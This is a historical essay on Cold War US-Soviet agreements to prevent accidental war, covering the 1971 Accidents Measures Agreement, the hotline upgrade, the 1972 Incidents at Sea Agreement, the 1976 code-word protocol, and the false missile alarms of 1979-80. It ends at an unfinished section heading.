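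When American satellites detect the test launch, the operators already have a harmless explanation to consider at their first conference, and they can check whether the launch matches the place and time in the notice. This matters most in a crisis, if leaders then act on warnings from a single kind of sensor, as Barrett and colleagues assume.

If Moscow has not given notice of the launch, the objects are unidentified, and Article 3 requires the Americans to tell Moscow what they have seen if they think it could lead to war. If a question and its answer each took 17 minutes, as Kosygin's message of June 1967 did, the exchange would last 34 minutes, and the missile would land before it ended. Advance notice is therefore the most valuable part of the agreement in this case, because it arrives before anyone has to make a decision.

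The agreement is less helpful if a test goes wrong. Suppose Moscow has given notice, but the missile veers off course and heads for Alaska with a dummy warhead. Article 2 hardly applies, because there is no nuclear weapon on board. Article 5 covers unexplained nuclear incidents, and a stray test missile without a bomb is a doubtful example. A sensible Soviet government would use the hotline at once, but no article clearly obliges it to do so.

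### What the text left to each government

Many of the agreement's duties depend on the judgment of the government that must perform them. Each country decides which of its safeguards need improving. It must report an incident or a radar contact only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war, and in practice it must judge that risk itself, within minutes. A government that wants to hide an embarrassing accident can decide that it posed no risk of war.

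The agreement also omits many activities that could alarm a rival. Article 4 requires notice only of missile launches, so neither side had to announce bomber flights, exercises or alerts. It does not cover tests within a country's own borders, however large, or launches that do not head toward the other party. It is also unclear how the article applies to missiles launched from submarines, which begin their flight outside national territory. The article does not specify how far ahead a government must give notice or what the notice must contain. A notice that gave only the month of a launch would arguably comply, though it would be of little use to a radar operator.

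The agreement does not restrict how quickly either side may fire back. It has no article on launching missiles on warning of an attack, although a false alarm is most dangerous to a country that plans to do so. In 1970 American officials had thought they should repeat to the Soviets that neither country should feel compelled to rely on launching on warning.

The agreement provides for no inspections and no body to investigate complaints, and the two governments consult under Article 7 only when both agree to. The lack of inspection matters much more for some articles than for others. Each country's own satellites and radars would detect a missile launched toward it without notice, so Article 4 needs little inspection. Nobody outside the Soviet Union could tell whether Soviet safeguards had improved under Article 1. Article 3 is the hardest to check, since only the Americans would know that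 an American warning system had malfunctioned.

Article 3 may also be the hardest to obey. A government whose warning system seems to be failing must consider whether its rival is jamming the system before an attack, yet the article obliges it to tell that rival about the problem. The message could prevent a disaster if the rival did not cause the failure, but it would confirm to an attacker that the jamming works. The wording allows a government to avoid this dilemma by deciding that the risk of war is too small to report.

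Inspectors could hardly have helped, since a false alarm would be over long before they arrived. Inspection would also have exposed each side's command systems to its rival, which neither government was likely to accept. The agreement's loose wording was probably necessary to reach any agreement at all, and it explains why neither side could expect to lose much by signing. On that view, the agreement's main effect was to establish that certain messages were expected, so that a leader who sent one would not seem to be panicking or playing a trick.

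### Satellites for the hotline

Article 6 made the hotline the main channel for urgent messages, but the hotline's cable was vulnerable. The second working group dealt with that, and the two governments signed an agreement to improve the link on the same day as the Accidents Measures Agreement. The *Annex to the Agreement*, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, describes the engineering.

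The governments added two satellite circuits. The United States provided one through Intelsat, an international organization that ran communications satellites, and the Soviet Union provided the other through its Molniya II satellites. Each circuit needed a ground station at both ends, so the Americans agreed to run a Molniya station on their territory, and the Soviets an Intelsat station on theirs. Messages would no longer depend on the cable, and if one satellite system broke down, the other could take over. The satellite circuits would become the main ones once the responsible agencies on both sides were satisfied that they were reliable.

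Each circuit could carry a telephone call, but the leaders were to keep typing, each in his own language. The United States sold the Soviet Union more of the machines, which still used one-time tape.

Each government could now have several terminals and choose where to put them, so the president could have one at the White House, which had none when the June 1967 war began. The annex required each side to be able to switch quickly between terminals but allowed only one to be connected at a time, so that two offices in the same capital could not send separate messages.

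Each country paid for the ground stations on its own territory and for sending messages through the satellite system it provided, and neither paid the other for the circuits. Each also had to warn the other well in advance if it planned to change its satellites in a way that might affect the link. The old cable and radio circuits were to stay in service until the agencies on both sides agreed that they no longer needed them.

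## The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972

The Accidents Measures Agreement had no rules for American and Soviet warships, which by the late 1960s met at sea almost every day and sometimes collided. Naval officers negotiated such rules in separate talks that overlapped with SALT, and made them much more specific than anything in the 1971 agreement.

### Shadowing, buzzing and shouldering

In the 1950s the dangerous encounters happened in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate Soviet radars, and Soviet forces shot down some of the planes. More than a hundred airmen died in these clashes, according to McKinney's (2019) review of David Winkler's history *Incidents at Sea*. Satellites took over much of this spying from 1960.

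In July of that year the American submarine *George Washington* fired a Polaris missile from under water. Soviet strategists had thought that nuclear weapons made navies irrelevant, but now the weapons could be launched from the sea, and Moscow gave its fleet a higher priority. It began by sending out intelligence ships disguised as trawlers, which followed American aircraft carriers and got in their way. These ships were unarmed, so a collision with one was unlikely to turn into a fight. In the second half of the 1960s, Soviet destroyers armed with guns and torpedoes joined in.

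A carrier has to hold a steady course while aircraft take off and land, so a destroyer that cuts across its bow can stop the flying or cause a collision. American escorts therefore moved between the carrier and the intruder and edged toward the intruder until it turned away, a maneuver sailors call shouldering. Aircraft buzzed ships by passing low over them. Crews aimed weapons and targeting radars at each other and shone searchlights into each other's bridges. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, says both sides did these things routinely.

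The mock attacks were probably the most dangerous, because a real attack begins the same way. A captain who sees a bomber coming straight at him has seconds to decide whether the attack is real.

### The *Walker*, May 1967

On 9 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer began following the American carrier *Hornet*, which was exercising in the Sea of Japan. The next morning the destroyer *Walker* took over keeping the Soviet ship away. In two hours one observer counted fourteen Soviet approaches to within a hundred yards, two of them to within fifty feet, according to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016). At 11:06 the hulls rubbed together for about a minute. The *Walker* lost a radio antenna, and the Soviet ship's whaleboat was left dangling in the water.

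A second Soviet destroyer arrived on 11 May and also tried to get past the *Walker* to the carrier. Late that afternoon it turned across the *Walker*'s bow, and the collision left a small hole above the waterline in each ship. Nobody was hurt on either day.

Each navy thought the other had collided with it on purpose. Within two minutes of the second collision, the Soviet ship flashed a message blaming the *Walker*, and the American captain, Stephan McClaren, concluded that its crew must have written the message in advance. Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, who commanded the Soviet navy, argued in the newspaper *Izvestia* that an accident was impossible because the same American ship had hit two Soviet ships in about a day, in clear weather, and had already hung out fenders to protect its side. Neither the message nor the fenders are strong evidence of intent, since after the first collision a careful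 captain might well have got fenders ready and an angry one might well have prepared a complaint.

The two countries' accounts disagree even about which Soviet ship was involved. American histories call the first Soviet destroyer the *Besslednyi*. Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, make a good case that it was the *Veskii*, whose commander, Anatoly Sobolev, published his recollections in 2005. Sobolev wrote that he had intelligence officers on board who wanted photographs of the *Davidson*, a new type of American escort, so he had to get within 200 to 300 meters of it. He also said that the *Walker* ran into his ship.

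The governments exchanged protests over the collisions. The State Department summoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires, and the Soviet foreign ministry summoned Llewellyn Thompson, the ambassador who would help draft the hotline messages a month later. In Washington, the Republican leader in the House, Gerald Ford, suggested that captains should have specific guidance on protecting their ships, including with weapons. Gorshkov called this irresponsible and warned of what could follow if captains answered a collision with gunfire.

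### Two and a half years without an answer

In 1968 the State Department proposed talks on "safety at sea" to the Soviet foreign ministry. FAS dates the offer to March, while Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, dates it to April. The Soviet government did not take up the offer. On 25 May a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier *Essex*, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing the whole crew.

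On 9 November 1970 the British carrier *Ark Royal* was flying aircraft in the eastern Mediterranean when a Soviet destroyer, the *Bravyy*, crossed ahead of it to disrupt the operation. The carrier could not avoid a collision, which threw seven Soviet sailors into the water, and two of them died. Moscow accepted the American proposal the next day.

The Naval Historical Foundation presents this as cause and effect, but a government seldom settles such a question in one day, so Moscow was probably already preparing to accept. It had other reasons to do so. SALT was a year old, and the Soviet navy had just held an exercise with more than 200 ships. More ships at sea meant more chances of a collision. McKinney reports that Soviet leaders apparently feared that their young and inexperienced officers would start a confrontation between the superpowers.

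### Moscow and Washington, 1971 and 1972

Nixon's staff prepared for the talks as they would for any other negotiation with Moscow. In February 1971 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and the military chiefs to study American proposals and likely Soviet positions, with particular attention to military and intelligence factors, and to consider allies' interests.

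The first round of talks took place in Moscow in October 1971. John Warner, then under secretary of the navy, led the American delegation. The two chairmen signed a provisional understanding that met all the main American aims, partly because the Soviets agreed to put off discussing the behavior of aircraft near other aircraft, which Warner had no authority to discuss. Warner warned that the Soviets would withhold final approval until a second round had dealt with the subject.

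Washington was wary of that subject. In *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, Helmut Sonnenfeldt (1971), a member of Kissinger's staff, thought a formal agreement was probably in the American interest, but wanted a study first to make sure it would not hamper operations or intelligence gathering. Kissinger (1971) ordered the study a week later in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*. He asked what rules for American aircraft near Soviet aircraft and ships would imply, and whether the two navies or the two governments should make the agreement. The final agreement was between the governments, and the heads of the two navies signed it.

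The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, days before Nixon left for the Moscow summit. Warner, by then secretary of the navy, signed the agreement with Gorshkov on 25 May, four years to the day after the crash near the *Essex*. According to William Smith's *Incidents-At-Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the talks took only two sessions of nine days each, whereas the first SALT agreements took two and a half years. Smith credits the speed to practical talks between naval staffs, away from political attention. It also helped that, as with the accident measures, neither side had to give up any weapons.

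### How close is too close

The Soviets had wanted the agreement to set minimum distances between the two sides' ships and aircraft. The Americans refused. They wanted captains and pilots to follow the "rules of the road", the international regulations for preventing collisions, which let them judge what distance is safe.

The Soviet idea of fixed distances had advantages. With a numerical limit, a pilot knows in advance how near he can go, and a captain who sees a plane cross the line has some reason to suspect more than curiosity. In 2017, after Russian jets had flown low over American destroyers, the U.S. Naval Institute published an article arguing for fixed distances on similar grounds. According to the article, American rules oblige a commander to defend his ship against hostile intent, which is hard to read in a fast pass at deck level, and radar, GPS and computers now make distances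 easy to measure.

Distances between ships were harder to measure in 1972, and a fixed minimum distance would also have caused disputes. Suppose the limit had been 500 meters and a Soviet destroyer was following a carrier at 600. If the carrier turned into the wind to launch aircraft, the ships might come within 400 meters of each other, and each captain could accuse the other of breaking the rule.

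The Americans also objected that a fixed distance would limit their freedom of movement, since it would have kept them out of the water around every Soviet ship, wherever it went. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer, thinks the delegation was right to refuse, and he warns that China would use the same demand as a first step toward ending American surveillance near its coast. But the rule would have hurt Soviet intelligence as well, because any limit above 300 meters would have barred Sobolev from taking his photographs.

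The Soviets gave way and accepted general wording, on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question later. The summit probably helped. The two governments had announced Nixon's visit in the same week as the first round, and McKinney says this made the talks more urgent. But the disagreement continued. In 2016 a Russian admiral who chaired the parliament's defense committee complained that the agreement named no distance.

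### The rules

The agreement applied on and over the high seas, meaning the waters beyond any country's territorial sea. It first required captains to follow the existing collision rules strictly. This alone would not have changed much, since the two sides had already accused each other of breaking those rules in 1967. The rules also assume that two ships want to avoid each other, so they were little help when one captain was trying to reach a carrier and another was trying to block him. The negotiators therefore added rules for such encounters.

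| What crews did in the 1960s | What the agreement required |
|---|---|
| Cut into a carrier's formation or across its bow | Avoid maneuvers that hinder a formation; stay well clear of ships launching or recovering aircraft |
| Followed a rival ship at very close range | Keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision; do not embarrass or endanger the ship under surveillance |
| Aimed weapons or made mock bombing runs | No simulated attacks by ships or aircraft |
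| Shone searchlights into a bridge | No lighting up the bridge of a passing ship |
| Buzzed ships | Approach with caution; no aerobatics over ships and no dropping of dangerous objects near them |

Among sailors, to "embarrass" a ship means to hamper its movements. Surveillance remained legal, so under these rules the Soviet destroyers of 1967 could have followed the *Hornet* from a safe distance for as long as they liked, but they could not have darted at it. The *Walker* would also have had to behave differently, because ships operating close together had to stay well clear of each other, which is hard to reconcile with shouldering another ship away.

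To prevent misunderstandings, the agreement also required ships in sight of each other to signal what they were doing, using international signals or others that the two sides agreed on. The navies drew up a list of special signals, and a later version appears in the U.S. Navy's *OPNAVINST 5711.96C* (2008), the instruction that explains the agreement to American crews. One signal warned that a ship was towing survey equipment, which another ship might otherwise run over. Ships exercising with submerged submarines also had to show a signal, but the agreement had no rules for submarines trailing one another.

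Each country had to give notice, as a rule three to five days ahead, of anything it planned to do on the high seas that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as firing a missile into the ocean. The warnings went out through the ordinary international services for mariners and airmen, so ships of every country received them.

Cheating was easier to spot than under the 1971 agreement, because the crew of an American ship could photograph a pilot making a mock attack on it. But the crew might not be able to prove who had started the incident.

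The agreement probably helped the Americans more in one respect, because it protected flight operations on their big carriers. The Soviets gained limits on what American pilots could do around Soviet ships and bombers.

### Lost luggage and the first review

The two countries sent complaints about broken rules through their naval attachés, and their admirals discussed the complaints at yearly reviews, which the countries took turns hosting.

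The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), Vice Admiral John Weinel, who led the American team, told its members beforehand not to boast, not to look down on the Russians and not to try to learn any secrets, even if the Soviets were building seventeen aircraft carriers. He also told them to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right and to "be absolutely, completely honest with them!"

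Weinel then broke his own rule when the Soviet delegation's luggage missed its connection in New York. The next morning Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, still in the previous day's clothes, asked him where it was. For reasons he never understood, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it but should be done by about ten o'clock. Alekseyev calmly ordered breakfast, and for the rest of the visit he told people what an honest man Weinel was. A year later in Moscow, the Soviet officers who met Weinel's plane looked at their watches while his bags were unloaded, and Alekseyev proudly handed him the bags after about four minutes.

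The story comes from Weinel's memory, and he may have embellished it over time. Still, it shows that the reviews could work only if each admiral was willing to believe some of what the other said about his ships, because no inspector or judge decided what had happened at sea.

The 1973 review also produced a protocol to the agreement, signed on 22 May, in which each side promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships. Soviet merchant ships had been a source of friction for years. Moscow complained that American planes buzzed those bound for North Vietnam, and the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State* records Kosygin's anger over a collision between an American destroyer and a Soviet merchant ship. He said the Americans had not even apologized, and the embassy replied that the destroyer had had the right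 of way. The protocol would not have settled that dispute, because it covered simulated attacks and added nothing about collisions.

### Why admirals did the talking

Diplomatic protests had achieved little. In the argument over the *Walker*, each foreign ministry had a public position to defend and little to gain from admitting that its own captain had been reckless. Naval officers could discuss how a ship had turned without implying that their governments were at fault, and the officers at the talks could get orders sent to the fleet. Winkler's dissertation concludes that the channel between the navies did more than ordinary diplomacy to change how they behaved.

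The Soviet navy had its own reason to preserve the agreement. Edward Melanson, an American captain who attended the reviews, thought the Americans saw it as a technical agreement, while the Soviet admirals saw it as a political one that set their service apart from the others by letting it deal directly with the US Navy. Pedrozo agrees that it raised the navy's prestige in a country known as a land power. This may help explain why the meetings continued after 1979, when most other contacts between the two militaries had stopped.

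The politicians also mattered. The State Department made the original offer, Kissinger's staff controlled the negotiating position, and the summit supplied the deadline. The admirals could keep their discussions technical because their governments had already decided they wanted fewer collisions.

The evidence also comes mainly from the American side. Winkler has written most of the English-language history of the agreement, and McKinney, who admires his book, points out that Winkler interviewed almost every important American but used virtually no Russian sources. We therefore know much more about why American officers liked the reviews than about what Soviet officers thought of them, or whether the Soviets thought the Americans were usually to blame.

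### Did the number of incidents fall?

American officials said the agreement reduced incidents at sea. FAS reports that John Lehman, Reagan's secretary of the navy, said in 1985 that incidents had become much rarer than before the agreement. Winkler writes that the number dropped substantially in the first ten years. Pedrozo gives the most precise figure, a fall from a hundred incidents a year to forty within two years of the agreement.

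That figure should be treated with caution because Pedrozo takes it from a 2009 article in the journal *China Security* and does not say who counted or what they counted. He cites the same article for the *Walker* collisions, which he dates to May 1968 instead of May 1967.

The number also fits badly with the list in Winkler's book. According to Bogart, in another review of *Incidents at Sea*, the book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, or about nine a year. At a hundred incidents a year, there would have been that many in less than three years. Winkler presumably listed only encounters he found in documents, while the higher figure may include every close pass that a captain reported.

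In the book, Bogart counts more than 300 reportable incidents from 1972 to 2016, or about seven a year, slightly fewer than before the agreement. The total includes encounters with the Russian and Chinese navies, although the United States had only a looser arrangement with China, the MMCA of 1998. The totals before and after 1972 may not be comparable, because the agreement gave crews a reason to report events that they might once have ignored. However, decades later the U.S. Navy reminded its commands that they were underreporting incidents with the Russians, and that this weakened its position at the yearly meetings.

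Any fall in incidents after 1972 could also have other causes. The United States was leaving Vietnam, so its ships and planes had less reason to encounter Soviet freighters there. Relations between the two governments were the best they had been in years, and Soviet officers were gaining experience. A fair comparison would need to count encounters as well as incidents, and none of these authors does.

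Two other kinds of evidence are more persuasive. Winkler's dissertation finds that a change in American policy brought the two navies into closer contact again after several quiet years, and that with small exceptions their conduct stayed professional. If incidents had fallen in the 1970s only because ships met less often, they should have returned to their old level when contact increased. Lehman also described specific corrections. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) quotes him telling reporters in 1983 that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next yearly meeting "and those practices stopped". The Soviets in turn had complained about how American fighters joined up with Soviet bombers, and the Americans changed their procedures. Lehman had an interest in saying that the system worked, but he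 was admitting that his own side had something to correct.

### The Black Sea, February 1988

On 12 February 1988 two Soviet frigates deliberately rammed two American warships off the Crimean coast. The *Bezzavetny* hit the cruiser *Yorktown*, and a smaller frigate, the *SKR-6*, hit the destroyer *Caron*. The agreement, then almost sixteen years old, did not apply because the American ships were inside the twelve-mile territorial sea that the Soviet Union claimed.

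Under international law, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross a country's territorial sea without permission if they do nothing threatening. The Soviet government held that foreign warships needed its consent. The United States rejected that, and since 1979 it had run a program of sending ships through waters where it thought coastal states claimed too much authority. The *Yorktown* and the *Caron* went to the Crimea to challenge the Soviet position.

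The 1972 rules could not prevent this kind of collision, because the Soviet captains hit the American ships deliberately, to enforce a border, and both governments understood what was happening. The dispute went straight back to the diplomats. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Issues Protest in Black Sea Encounter*, the Soviet foreign ministry summoned the American ambassador, while the Pentagon admitted its ships had been inside the twelve-mile zone but insisted they had a right to be there.

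The naval officers discussed it anyway. At that summer's annual review, a Soviet admiral called such voyages "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, who led the American delegation, agreed and afterwards recommended that the United States back off.

On 23 September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the two governments issued a joint statement that all ships, including warships, have the right of innocent passage without asking permission or giving notice. Pedrozo treats this as a change in the Soviet position on a question where both countries, as naval powers, had similar interests. McKinney sees an exchange in which Moscow conceded the principle in writing and Washington accepted, outside the text, that it no longer needed to send warships to assert the right. Mustin's advice to back off fits McKinney's reading better, although the statement records only the Soviet concession.

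## The agreements under strain, 1973 to 1985

The two navies held their first yearly review in May 1973, when relations between Washington and Moscow were good. Brezhnev visited the United States in June and signed an agreement with Nixon that covered much more than ships and accidents. A war in the Middle East tested that agreement within four months.

### A general promise to consult

In the *Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War*, which the leaders signed on 22 June 1973, the two governments promised to avoid military confrontations and to refrain from threatening or using force against each other, each other's allies or any other country "in circumstances which may endanger international peace and security". Under Article IV, if relations between any countries seemed to risk a nuclear war involving either of them, they would "immediately enter into urgent consultations". They remained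 free to keep their commitments to their allies.

The 1971 agreement specified which events required a message and which line would carry it, and the naval agreement listed what pilots must not do near a ship. The 1973 agreement specified no channel or deadline and did not require either side to keep its forces still during talks. It also ruled out threats of force, which both governments made in most crises. In June 1967, for example, Kosygin had threatened military action and Johnson had responded by moving a fleet.

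### October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers again backed opposite sides. The Security Council called for a cease-fire on 22 October, but Israeli forces kept advancing and trapped an Egyptian army. Brezhnev protested over the hotline. The link worked, but the US government already knew about the violations. According to the National Security Archive, Kissinger, by then secretary of state, had given the Israelis a "virtual green light" for them.

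On 24 October Brezhnev wrote to Nixon proposing that the two powers act together, and said that if the Americans refused, the Soviet Union might send in troops alone. A few days earlier Nixon himself had told Kissinger to work with Moscow on imposing a peace settlement, and Kissinger had refused.

Nixon was reportedly indisposed that night, so Kissinger met other senior officials without him. Early on 25 October, he and James Schlesinger, the defense secretary, raised American forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. Smithsonian magazine counts only four known worldwide increases of this kind, including one during the Cuban crisis. According to the National Security Archive, the alert was meant to deter a Soviet intervention, so it could work only if Moscow noticed it.

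Declassified CIA briefings suggest another motive. According to the news agency JTA, American intelligence believed that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. The two explanations are compatible, since such a cargo would have made an intervention look more likely.

In an article on the history website Bunk, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment called the alert "probably the most dangerous moment" of the second half of the Cold War. Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* summarizes the historian Sergey Radchenko's view that newer evidence shows "bad crisis management" on the Soviet side, where Americans had long seen an attempt to undermine their influence. Moscow sent no combat troops, either because the alert deterred Brezhnev or because he had never seriously meant to send them. Radchenko's reading makes the second explanation more likely.

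The two leaders could reach each other within minutes throughout the crisis. Brezhnev's letter was a kind of consultation, which Article IV called for. But it contained a threat that Article II ruled out, and the Americans replied with a threat of their own.

### Code words, 1976

The superpowers had more success in making the 1971 agreement quicker to use. According to the Defense Department's *Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis*, a paper for the White House from about 1977, hotline operators could get a message of two or three sentences to Moscow within five minutes of the president approving it, and translating an incoming Russian message took about ten minutes. Presidents had seldom used the line since 1967.

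The same paper contains a protocol of 30 September 1976, which took effect the following March. The negotiators had written out in advance the full text of six notices, so that an operator needed to send only a code word and a number:

- **ATOM 111** reported an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident in which a nuclear weapon might have exploded.
- **ATOM 222** reported that a warning system had detected unidentified objects, and asked for urgent clarification.
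- **ATOM 333** reported interference with a warning system or its communications, and also asked for clarification.
- **ATOM 444** reported that a missile without a nuclear warhead had gone astray and might leave the country's territory.
- **ATOM 555** asked the other side to explain an unexplained nuclear incident.
- **ATOM 666** told the other side about such an incident, so that it would not misread the sender's own actions.

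The fourth message filled a gap in the 1971 articles, which did not clearly cover a test missile that veered off course. Even then, the government that launched the missile decided whether the other side might misinterpret it. A government that received a question had to reply urgently with whatever it knew.

The protocol was apparently secret until the Carter presidential library released it in 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). So when the American warning system began to fail in 1979, outsiders could not ask why nobody had used the codes.

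### Four alarms in eight months

The United States had three kinds of conference for judging a warning. The second, the threat assessment conference, brought in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted four of these conferences between October 1979 and June 1980. Nobody had ever called the third, which would have brought in the president.

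On 3 October 1979 a radar on the Oregon coast mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon woke William Odom, the military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. Odom later told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The Pentagon needed about that long to send even a short message to Moscow over the hotline.

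On 15 March 1980 the Soviet navy fired four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as a training exercise. American computers calculated an unusual area where one of them might land. The 1971 agreement did not clearly require notice of such a launch.

The other two conferences, on 9 November 1979 and 3 June 1980, followed computer failures.

### November 1979

NORAD, the American and Canadian command that ran the warning system, was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack. For three minutes on 9 November 1979, the test data appeared on live displays at NORAD and other command posts. The displays showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the NORAD commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

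NORAD took eight minutes to be confident that there was no attack, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission*, which briefed NATO allies, gave the time as less than six minutes.

Accounts also differ on what the forces did. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the airborne command post, a plane from which the president could run a nuclear war, took off without him. The State Department assured the allies that no strategic nuclear unit had moved toward a higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. The State Department's account is less reliable. The political scientist Scott Sagan found that the department had blamed the fighter launches on an earlier alert that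 never happened, and it wanted to calm allies who were about to decide whether to accept new American missiles.

The most famous story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, later head of the CIA. Gates wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned in a third call that it was a false alarm. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates this to November 1979, but the Arms Control Association dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits June, when an alarm began before 2:30 a.m., but Gates attributes the alarm to a military exercise tape, which fits November. These conflicts are a reason to be cautious about the story, including the claim that Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter.

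### Who told Moscow

Nobody in Washington seems to have told Moscow about the November 1979 alarm. The declassified records mention no notice under the 1971 agreement, and newspapers had the story by 11 November. Within three days Ambassador Dobrynin had delivered *Oral Message by L. I. Brezhnev to President Carter* (Brezhnev, 1979), in which Brezhnev wrote of his "extreme anxiety" and called the false signal "fraught with a tremendous danger". Press reports that nobody had informed the president or the defense secretary worried him most.

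American officials disagreed about how to reply. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, argued in a memorandum that false alerts were not rare and that Americans would worry too if they heard of one in the Soviet Union. He thought the draft reply "gratuitously insulting". The Pentagon and Brzezinski prevailed, partly because Secretary of State Cyrus Vance accidentally approved the harsher version. On 4 December a middle-ranking official gave the Soviet embassy a reply that called Brezhnev's message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and said American forces were under reliable control. The Soviets answered that they had not meant to start a polemic and that their concern was "profound and natural".

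Washington had some excuse for not using the hotline during the alarm. A message sent as soon as the screens showed an attack would have reached Moscow just as NORAD was concluding that there was no attack, and Soviet leaders would have learned that the Americans thought they were under attack. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement was also a poor fit, because the sensors had detected nothing and only the displays were wrong.

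None of this explains why Washington didn't tell Moscow about the incident in the following days. Once the alarm was over, an official could have explained the fighters and the command plane in a paragraph. Instead Brezhnev learned about them from the press or from his own intelligence services, and his complaint led to a quarrel about tone. Washington apparently judged the incident not dangerous enough to report.

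### June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. The duty officer sent bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. NORAD said its sensors showed nothing, the display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then missiles appeared again, this time from Soviet territory, and soon the Pentagon's screens showed an attack too.

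A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to confirm that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. NORAD could not see what its equipment was sending.

Hart and Goldwater found that within minutes every command post had decided the data were false. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern an attack would produce, and the posts were receiving different figures. Yet the alert lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Under standard procedures, this led the Pacific Command's airborne command post to take off, after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

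Three days later, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, the false missile warnings recurred and bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then changed the format of the test message and installed a display of its outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should check NORAD's warnings against the sensors before alerting the bombers.

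Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to nuclear war, because trained people had judged the data correctly. Sagan is less reassured, arguing that the officers might have reacted more strongly if the false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Such a coincidence was quite possible, since the Soviet launches that prompted the March conference came only eleven weeks before the chip failed.

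American precautions could also have alarmed the Soviets. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw the alert might start one of their own, setting off a "chain reaction". An official would not rule it out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. An ATOM 666 notice could have reduced this danger, although a computer fault might not have counted as a "nuclear incident". Again, the records mention no such notice.

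This time the Soviets asked about the alarms through diplomats. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, raised them with the American ambassador. On 16 June Dobrynin asked the new secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, about them, and Muskie told him that human judgment would prevent a war.

### The hotline and Afghanistan

Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979, between the two computer failures. Carter sent Brezhnev a message over the hotline on 28 December, the news agency UPI (1979) reported the next day. According to the text on the website Alpha History, he called the invasion "a clear threat to the peace" and warned that it could be a lasting turning point in relations. He rejected the Soviet explanation that Afghan leaders had asked for the troops.

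Moscow's reply to Carter's appeal about Afghanistan arrived early on Saturday. The minutes in the CPSU Politburo's *Reply to an appeal of President Carter about the issue of Afghanistan* (1979) show that the Communist Party's leadership approved a draft, ordered that it go by the direct link, and sent copies to eight officials, including Brezhnev. The reply began by rejecting Carter's assessment entirely.

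Carter probably used the hotline because it was the most serious way to protest. He did not need it to find out what was happening, and neither leader had misunderstood the other. He got an authoritative answer within about a day, but the Soviets did not withdraw. The exchange is good evidence that the line stayed open when relations were at their worst in years, but it had nothing to do with accidental war.

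### Flight 007, September 1983

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace on its way from Alaska to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. None of the agreements covered an attack on an airliner. The Soviet government first evaded responsibility and then claimed that the plane had been spying, and it argued with the US government in public and at the United Nations.

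INCSEA did apply to the American search for the airliner's wreck in the Sea of Japan, which Soviet ships tried to obstruct. By American accounts, they crossed close ahead of the search vessels and risked collisions, which the 1972 rules forbade. The Soviet captains probably had orders to keep the Americans away from the flight recorders, and in that case the violations were a decision by the Soviet government, as in the Black Sea in 1988. Still, the US Navy could protest specific maneuvers under rules that both sides accepted, which diplomats could not do about the airliner.

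The shooting frightened some Soviet officials too. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) quotes the diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, a senior Communist Party official and later Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser. He wrote that the world could perish within minutes through "a nervous breakdown" of one of the two leaders.

### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September

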